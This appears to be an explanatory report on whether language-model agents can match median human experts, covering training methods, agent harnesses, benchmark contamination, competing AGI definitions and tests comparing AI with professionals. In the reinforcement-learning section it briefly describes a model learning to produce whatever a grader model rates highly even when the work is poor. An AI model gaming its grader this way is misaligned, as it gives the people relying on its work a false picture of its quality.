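# Whether large language models can reach human-expert-level AGI within a few years

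## The question, and how a language model becomes an agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do most of the mental work people do, whereas older AI systems each did one thing, such as play chess or recognise faces. Researchers define AGI in many ways. Under the definition at issue, which is fairly concrete, a system must do most tasks that need no physical work at least as well as half of the adults skilled in each task. This report calls this the median-expert threshold. Some people hold that agents built on today's large language models already reach it, others expect them to reach it within a few years, and others think a language model is the wrong kind of machine to reach it. Who is right depends a good deal on how these systems work and on which future systems still count as the same kind of system.

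### From predicting text to doing work

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. M4, a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for any one piece of text, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

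Training begins with pretraining. A program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and code, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and nudges every parameter so that this token becomes a little more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens. The measure of success is the average surprise per token on text kept out of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

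Engineers call $L$ the loss, or log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. If the logarithm is natural, as is customary, the network's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 2.2 or fewer. Although the change looks tiny, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of what people call intelligence in these models comes from this process, and that later techniques mainly harness it.

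A pretrained network continues text, which is different from doing what someone asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training program strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The most productive variety uses verifiable rewards, meaning that a computer can check the result: the software passes its tests, or the proof is valid. In one common form the model makes, say, 16 attempts $y_i$ at a problem $x$, each earning a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

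$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to that attempt and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If three of the 16 succeed, those three become more probable and the other 13 less so. If all succeed or all fail, nothing changes, so the method needs problems near the limit of what the model can do. Because the reward depends on the result, the model can also pick up methods that nobody demonstrated to it.

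This method needs a checker, and there is none for a legal memo or a marketing plan. Developers can use a second model as the grader, but the first model may then learn to write whatever gets a high grade, even if the work isn't good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint about OpenAI's newest model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Reinforcement learning also made models better at reasoning before they answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, and each step becomes input for the next. More steps require more computation, and users can usually set how much they want to pay for. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of commercial models, measured a cost of $0.82 per task for GPT-6 Astra at its low setting and $3.26 at its highest. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the improvement from reasoning.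 Mint's *Explained* reports Pachocki's caveat that such reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Progress therefore has at least two sources, pretraining and reasoning, and one can improve without the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the gains from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from reasoning and other training after pretraining, and that progress in pretraining has sped up again since.

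A model can only take account of what is in its context window, the stretch of text it processes at one time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the window of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as 1,000,000 tokens, enough for several long novels. The model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. Fable 5.2's built-in knowledge stops at June 2026, and anything it needs to know about a particular office has to be in the context window.

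### One office task, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. Software called a harness, or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, such as running programs and opening files, and passes the results back to the model. A model running in this loop towards a goal is an agent.

International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes an assignment from a test called AA-AnalystAgent, in which the agent uses expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme to work out what the programme spends on medical transport. The details of the run below are invented, but an agent would do the assignment this way.

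1. The harness puts the question into the context window, along with a list of the files and a description of the tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format: list the sheets in the first workbook.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the window.
4. The model now continues from everything in the window. Transport turns out to sit under two headings, so it asks for both.
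5. It writes a short program to add the figures. The program crashes on a cell that holds text, the harness passes back the error message, and the model writes a corrected version.
6. It checks the total against a subtotal in the report, finds that it counted one quarter twice, and fixes this.
7. It writes an answer with no further request, and the harness stops.

Nothing in the loop requires a new kind of network. The same next-token machinery runs each time on a longer text.

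OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in this test correctly on all five independent attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and about 91% (0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.625). An employer would want to know where in that range the rate falls and whether the failures are easy to spot.

Each pass through the loop is a turn. On one set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also scored lower than Sol on these tasks, possibly because it stopped early, but the turn count alone isn't enough to confirm this.

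Longer jobs overflow the context window. The older remedy was to have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, which can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* came with a harness feature that lets the model keep notes across several windows and search the earlier ones. A harness can also run many copies of the model at once. According to Anthropic, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop.

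The harness can change a result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's makers that Mowshowitz quotes. The model's parameters were the same both times, so a test result measures a model together with its harness.

### What a test score can hide

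Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks are persistently vulnerable to contamination. If the questions or close relatives of them were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall. OpenAI worried that this might be true of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. Harder flaws or stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, so we don't know how much of it is due to contamination. Still, Astra was far from mastering the skill when it scored 100%.

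Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models score near the maximum. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, in September for this reason. In the version of its index that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the weight. This helps with contamination, where models have seen test material in training, but it doesn't show whether the tasks resemble the work people do in their jobs.

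### Where the current paradigm ends

The current paradigm means large neural networks that developers pretrain on text and other data, train further by reinforcement learning, let reason at length, and run as agents with tools. A network with a changed architecture still belongs to this paradigm. M4, for example, has a new mechanism that cuts the working data it stores per token by a factor of four, but it is still the same kind of AI. Three other additions are harder to classify.

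Memory is one borderline case in deciding what counts as a language model. A model that keeps notes in a text file clearly still counts, even when the notes produce something that looks like learning. In a recent robot simulation from Artificial Analysis, each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes. Its parameters never change. A memory built into the network, with its own training, would be a bigger departure from a standard language model.

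Another is continual learning, which means updating the parameters during use so that the model improves lastingly from its work. The updates would use the same arithmetic as training, so an optimist could call this more of the same. A sceptic could fairly reply that it would be a different kind of system, because the parameters of today's products stay fixed during use.

Learned world models are networks that predict how a situation will change after an action, so that a system can try out a plan before acting on it. Google's Genie 4, which generates video worlds that a user can steer, opened to developers in November, according to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). A system still fits the definition if its language model calls such a simulator as a tool, but it hardly fits if the simulator does the planning and the language model only reports the outcome.

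The answer can depend on what counts as present methods. Suppose that in 2029 a system reaches the median-expert threshold and updates its parameters every night. People who said present methods would suffice will say they were right, and so will people who said something was missing. The least confusing convention is to count as present methods anything a harness can add to a fixed network as text, code or a tool. Parameters that change in use and planning inside a separate world model then fall just outside the definition, and forecasters should state when their forecasts depend on either.

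### Three claims that people run together

1. Agents already reach the threshold.
2. Agents will reach it within a few years by present methods.
3. No agent can reach it without a new kind of reasoning.

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, argues that AGI has, in a sense, already arrived. He reasons that "general" is the key word in AGI, and that language models serve a vast range of purposes while earlier AI systems each served one. He would date the arrival to GPT-3 in 2020. But he also grants that many tasks confound the models, even tasks that involve only symbols, so his argument shows that the models are broad but not whether they match skilled experts. OpenAI's announcement in September that GPT-6 Astra marks the start of an "AGI era", reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), is even vaguer.

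The case for human-expert-level AGI within a few years rests on trends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 1 December that he expects progress to accelerate again in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026), but he has an obvious interest in people believing it. OpenAI's loss figures are better evidence. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7. A model that did striking work in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, and at this year's pace the loss would fall from there to 0.7 in less than five months. But the figures come from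 one company and its own code, OpenAI says it does not know what the new abilities will be, and a falling loss does not show when an agent will match an average accountant.

Feng, Jin and colleagues were already asking in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) whether language models are all we need. Those who say a new kind of reasoning is needed often start from the work of François Chollet, whose concern Sloan sums up as never-before-seen puzzles that people solve in minutes while a large model struggles. Their claim holds only if present models cannot solve problems whose method was not in their training data, and if the work of a median expert requires solving such problems.

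It can be false that models already do something and still true that they soon will. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the best model in OpenAI's early September comparison was GPT-6 Astra, with 41.4%. By 10 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times. The top score passed half in about two months without a new kind of system. (The set-up matters here too, since Astra scored 69% in September on Artificial Analysis's own version of the test.) One benchmark's rise doesn't show that models will reach the median-expert threshold the same way, but it does show that listing today's failures isn't enough to refute a forecast.

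All three claims can also be false. For example, present methods might be enough in principle but still take 15 years to reach expert-level AGI because of shortages of money or chips, or government restrictions.

### The leading models, and the order of judgement

In early December 2026, which model leads depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.2 tops Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, in Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Mowshowitz notes that Fable's lead disappears at the next lower effort setting. Users voting blind rank Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks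 GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of professional work in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but finds it weak at software engineering. MiniMax admits that M4, which it unveiled on 3 December, lags well behind the best models outside China.

The judgement has to start by defining the threshold, including which experts and tasks count and what it means to do as well as those experts. Comparisons between agents and working professionals mean little without that definition, but with it they can settle whether agents have already reached the threshold. Tests on unfamiliar problems, along with original results in mathematics and science, help show whether a new kind of reasoning is needed. The next questions are what agents still lack and whether present methods can supply it. Dates come last, because an estimate of when agents will reach the threshold is not very useful until it is clear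 what remains to be done.

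## Fixing the threshold: what "50% of skilled experts" means

The median-expert threshold comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI, including Alan Turing's imitation game and OpenAI's charter, and concludes that a scale of levels would be more useful than a single endpoint. The scale measures performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard). The table follows the paper's September 2025 revision.

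| Level | Performance on a task | Narrow systems they place here | General systems they place here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing piecework through a website |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | The chatbots of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
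| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The writing checker Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. The revision kept that judgement and still uses the chatbots of 2023 as its examples, so the empty cells in the last column are not evidence about the agents of December 2026.

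The scale measures what a system can do, regardless of how, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a language model really thinks. It leaves out physical tasks, although Morris and colleagues accept that robotic skills would make a system more general. It includes metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. It also measures capability rather than deployment, so a system that could do an accountant's work qualifies even if the law bars accounting firms from using it.

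A system's capability can be hard to separate from how people use it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert in theory but possibly only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work. An agent that performs well only after a specialist has built a harness for it is similarly hard to rate.

### The people in the comparison

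On this ladder, the phrase "human-expert level" is ambiguous. The 50th percentile of skilled adults is the Competent level, while the level named Expert starts at the 90th. If 1,000 tax accountants were ranked from best to worst, a Competent system would do about as well as number 500 and an Expert system about as well as number 100. The dispute here is about the 50th percentile. People who disagree about whether AI has reached expert level may agree about every test result but be using different thresholds.

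Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, their example, that means everyone who is literate and fluent in the language. This is a generous definition of "skilled", since most of these people don't write for a living. Skilled adults and professionals are nearly the same group in contract law, because few people draft contracts without training. The groups differ a lot in writing, teaching or programming, so a system could outperform the median adult who can program but not the median professional programmer. Because the disputed claim is about experts, working professionals are the fairer comparison group wherever a profession exists.

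Evaluators can easily end up comparing a model with people in general instead of skilled people. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who have learned to draw.

The "50% of skilled experts" threshold leaves open whether the experts may use tools, including AI tools. This now matters because many professionals work with AI. An agent would have to match what an accountant can do unaided or, if the accountant may use the same agent, what the two can do together. It could meet the second standard only if the accountant added nothing. The unaided comparison is closer to the original idea of human ability, but the aided one would be more useful to an employer deciding whom to hire.

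### The tasks, and how many of them

Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and existing lists differ enormously in how finely they divide work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites an American database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills. If a list splits programming into 50 tasks and counts negotiation as one, a good programming agent will appear to do most of the listed tasks.

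"Most" is also unclear. The Competent level requires 50th-percentile performance on most cognitive tasks. For testing, Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100%, and decline to set a number such as 90%. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. An agent that matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks would pass if "most" means more than half and fail if it means 90%. A critic with a good example from the other 30% could also claim to have shown that the agent isn't Competent.

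*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, also identifies these gaps. It gives the ladder only partial marks on two criteria, because the match between percentiles and levels needs further specification and there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. The ladder is also coarse about breadth, with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades breadth in steps, including one for agents that can operate successfully across most human cognitive task domains.

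It would be more useful to know whether some tasks are compulsory. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, but they don't say whether a system that lacks it could still qualify by doing well at everything else. Today's agents rely on notes and context to learn, and whether these are enough depends on how long the test requires the learning to last.

"Most" plainly means more than half, and this is the easiest reading for the claim that AI has already arrived to satisfy. If the claim fails on this reading, it also fails on the stricter ones, but it could hold here and still fail on those.

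### The threshold as a formula

For a task $t$, let $p(t)$ be the chance that the system's attempt beats the attempt of a skilled adult picked at random. Leaving ties aside for the moment, the threshold requires $p(t)$ to be at least 0.5 on most tasks. With $N$ tasks of equal weight, this means

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p(t)\ge 0.5\big] > \frac{1}{2}$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A stricter reading of "most" replaces the ½ on the right with, say, 0.9.

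The formula compares the system with people on each task separately, then counts the tasks on which it meets the standard. No human would pass, because a median lawyer is usually not also a median radiographer, let alone a median translator and structural engineer. An agent could therefore fall short of the threshold while being competent at far more kinds of work than any single person.

The formula also doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so an agent can reach the threshold with a failure rate that would get a person dismissed. Suppose an agent writes a superb legal brief 55 times in 100 and an unusable one the other 45 times. If the superb briefs beat nearly every lawyer's, $p(t)$ is about 0.55 and the agent passes on this task. The median lawyer rarely produces an unusable brief, and few law firms would treat the two as equals.

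Several other figures of 50% circulate in this debate, and people often confuse them with the one in the definition.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile of skilled adults | How many skilled people the system matches at one task | How many tasks it does this well |
| 50% average win rate | The share of all comparisons that the system wins, with every task pooled | Whether the wins all come from the same few tasks |
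| 50% success rate | The share of attempts that meet a fixed standard | How often skilled people meet it |
| 50% of tasks | The share of tasks on which the system reaches some standard | What the standard is |
| 50% probability by a date | A forecaster's confidence | Anything about present performance |

Matching 50% of skilled experts is different from two other uses of 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses 50% as a success rate in its time horizons, which give the length of task that a model completes half the time. The DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses it as a probability, and has long given a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2028.

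The average win rate is the easiest to mistake for the threshold, because it too compares AI with people. Imagine an agent that beats everyone on half the tasks and nobody on the rest. It wins 50% of all comparisons, but it reaches the median on exactly half the tasks, and half is not most. The two measures can come apart in either direction:

| Agent | Average win rate | Share of tasks at or above the median | More than half? |
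|---|---|---|---|
| Beats everyone on half the tasks, nobody on the rest | 50% | 50% | No |
| Beats 49% of skilled adults on 51% of tasks, everyone on the rest | 74% | 49% | No |
| Beats 51% of skilled adults on 60% of tasks, nobody on the rest | 31% | 60% | Yes |

The agent in the last row loses more than two thirds of its comparisons and still passes, which is a good reason to ask for the average win rate as well as the share of tasks. But the agent in the middle row shows that the average can't replace the share.

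### What to do with ties

Many tests compare AI with professionals by showing a judge a piece of work from each without saying who made which. The judge picks the better one or calls a tie. The best known of these tests is OpenAI's GDPval, which is built from professional assignments. Reports often give the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's.

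Suppose the AI's work wins 30% of the comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30%. The AI is level with the professionals, because it wins as often as it loses. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50%, but the win-or-tie rate is 70%, which makes the AI sound well ahead.

An AI that wins as often as it loses against professionals has a win-or-tie rate of 50% plus half the tie rate. With 40% ties, that rate is 70%. A win-or-tie rate of 50% would then mean 10% wins, 40% ties and 50% losses, so the professionals would win five times as often as the AI.

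The distortion is easy to see in pass-or-fail tasks. If skilled people complete a task 90% of the time and an agent independently completes it 50% of the time, both succeed in 45% of pairings and both fail in 5%, so 50% are ties. The agent alone succeeds in another 5%. Its win-or-tie rate is therefore 55%, above the 50% threshold, even though it fails five times as often as the skilled people do. Counting each tie as half a win gives the agent 30%.

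Splitting ties is safer than counting them all in the AI's favour. There is a case for counting them all, since the definition requires only that the AI perform at least as well as half the experts. But a judge may also call a tie because they can't tell which work is better, are in a hurry, or lack the expertise to see the difference. A judge who called everything a tie would give any system a win-or-tie rate of 100%. The best practice is to publish wins, ties and losses separately so that readers can calculate the score themselves.

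### Tests that start from human abilities

Some researchers think lists of jobs are the wrong place to start. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. They score a system out of 10 on each ability, for a maximum total of 100.

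| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The breakdown by ability is more informative than the totals people usually quote. Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 come from handling images and sound, including the two points gained in working memory. Another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it, stayed at zero. Retrieval stayed at 4 because both models recalled material fluently but lost all the points for accuracy by making things up.

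Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 points with none for memory storage and would then have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability. They also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. Nobody knows whether the ten abilities matter equally in office work, which includes tasks as different as choosing a file format for a client and moving a mouse pointer quickly. The tests are graded by hand, so two graders could reach different totals. GPT-5's score of 57 describes a 2025 model that is well behind the leading models of December 2026.

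The test also measures something different from the median-expert threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how, so a system could score 100 and still know less tax law than the median tax accountant. A system could also do most office work as well as the median professional but lose points for a poor sense of rhythm, which the test covers under auditory processing. GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 is therefore not a measure of how much of a person's job it could do.

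The two frameworks also treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover for a weakness, as when a very long context window stands in for missing long-term memory. They regard these workarounds as brittle, and expect this one to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. On the Levels of AGI ladder, a workaround that gets the task done counts as performance. The ladder's approach seems right for the narrow question of whether an agent matches an expert at a task, as long as some of the tasks last for weeks.

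Google DeepMind has since produced its own ability-based test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. A tester would give a system many private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions and with the same tools. The tester would then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

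Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, rather than a sample of experts. Three of the researchers behind the 2023 ladder, including Legg, also worked on this framework, so the same laboratory now has two measures that use a "50%" figure. Beating half of high-school graduates at reasoning is much easier than matching half of actuaries at pricing insurance.

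The framework is harder to satisfy in another respect. It treats scoring above the human median in all ten faculties as a notable result, and reaching the 99th percentile in all ten as a stronger one. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a marked weakness in even one faculty would be unable to do some things that most people can do. They concede that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

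The test is only a plan so far, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for it, with large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. They would evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and users never use the model alone. This suits a claim about agents, but they acknowledge that it makes a model's score depend on its harness.

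### Legg's two definitions and OpenAI's charter

Legg separates minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds are capable of, including the work of the most exceptional scientists and artists. The median-expert threshold is well below full AGI, but it also differs from minimal AGI. Ordinary people can't draft a merger agreement, so a system could reach minimal AGI without matching specialists. A system could also match half of the specialists in most fields and still fall short of minimal AGI because it fails at something nearly everyone finds easy.

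OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which humans. "Outperform" is stricter than "match", and Morris and colleagues place the charter's standard near their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, which is two levels above Competent, the median-expert threshold. A company that followed its charter strictly would be slower to announce AGI than someone using the Competent level.

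The charter also includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could qualify as a Competent AGI even if it is only ever used as a tool that a person supervises at every step.

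Counting by economic value changes the result too. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and ten of them account for 60% of all wages. A system that outperforms people only at those ten would outperform them at 60% of work by value, but at only 10% of the kinds of task. If physical work counts, a system without a body is also at a large disadvantage. Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

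Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI even more commercially, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. This objection seems decisive, because profit measures a product's success, and a product can succeed with abilities in only one field.

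### Uneven abilities

All these tests have to account for jaggedness, where a system is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and so reach different views of how capable it is. Anyone writing a formal definition faces the same choice when deciding how to combine many results into one verdict.

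Morris, Altman and colleagues give a way to measure the unevenness. For each task they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which is a measure of how much people differ:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A value of 0 is average, and +2 is better than about 98% of people if ability follows a bell curve. Capping the values at, say, +3 and −3 keeps one exceptional skill from dominating the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across tasks, so it is 0 for a system that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything.

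The worked example uses two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Whether the model was better than the human average depends on how one combines the two results. Its mean score was +0.49, which is above the human average. Its weakest result was below average, roughly in the bottom 16% of people. It beat the average on one of the two tests, which again is half and not most.

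The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored +2.29 and +0.47, above the human average on both tests, so the three rules give the same result for it. Its index fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few for a conclusion about general ability, and Morris, Altman and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. But they show that the choice of rule matters most when a system is very uneven, and can stop mattering within one generation of models.

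| Test | People in the comparison | How it treats uneven ability |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Competent level | Median skilled adult | Share of tasks |
| A Definition of AGI | Highly proficient, well-educated adult | Average below 100 points, everything required for 100 |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Adults with upper secondary education | Minimum across ten faculties |
| Legg's minimal AGI | People in general | Minimum across what people can typically do |
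| Legg's full AGI | The best human minds | Minimum across all human cognition |
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified humans | Share of economically valuable work |

An average favours systems that are very strong in some areas, and it makes progress look smooth. A minimum favours sceptics, who need only one persistent failure to deny that AGI has arrived. A threshold based on the share of tasks passed is usually met earlier than a minimum, because it allows any failure, however bad, as long as failures stay in the minority. "A Definition of AGI" reports progress as an average, so a score of 57 looks like more than halfway, but it counts only a score of 100 as AGI, which is in effect a minimum because a system with any remaining weakness can't reach it.

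Hendrycks and colleagues defend focusing on the weakest ability by comparing a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. Many jobs work this way. If an agent handles nine steps of an insurance claim as well as the median claims handler but can't do the tenth, a person still has to do it.

On the other hand, most people would fail a standard based on the minimum. If the ten faculties in DeepMind's framework were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would pass. It would be strange to conclude that the other ten lack general intelligence. Organisations also often get round individual weaknesses by giving the work to somebody else.

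Much of this disagreement goes away if the tasks are whole pieces of work, such as a finished insurance claim or a complete set of accounts. A missing step then ruins the result, and the agent loses the comparison on that task. Its weakest ability counts against it only on tasks that need that ability. The agent's success rate on whole tasks is therefore a fairer test of the median-expert claim than an average over separate skills or a minimum across them, provided the tasks are long and varied enough to expose the weaknesses that matter at work.

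## Comparing agents with working professionals

Two tests that compare AI with paid professionals give very different results for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). On GDPval, a set of office assignments, expert graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 71% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, it did as well as the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. The model ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Someone could cite either figure as proof of whether the model meets the median-expert threshold, so it matters how the testers arrived at each.

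### Choosing the work and the people

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital, meaning that GPT-4o classified at least 60% of their tasks as digital. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers, and workers across all 44 together earn $3 trillion a year.

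Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work. In one example from the 2026 conference version of *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document of detailed instructions and a set of screenshots into a printable guide to booking members' accommodation. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

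*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. The researchers paid freelancers on the platform Upwork an average of $41 for a past project, including the brief, the input files and the final product. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, covering work such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project had originally taken 29 hours and cost $633, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

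Real commissions are a more realistic test than invented ones, but Mazeika and colleagues had to leave out a lot of work, including projects that involve talking to a client, projects whose results take months to appear, and anything evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software. The last exclusion removes some of the work agents do best.

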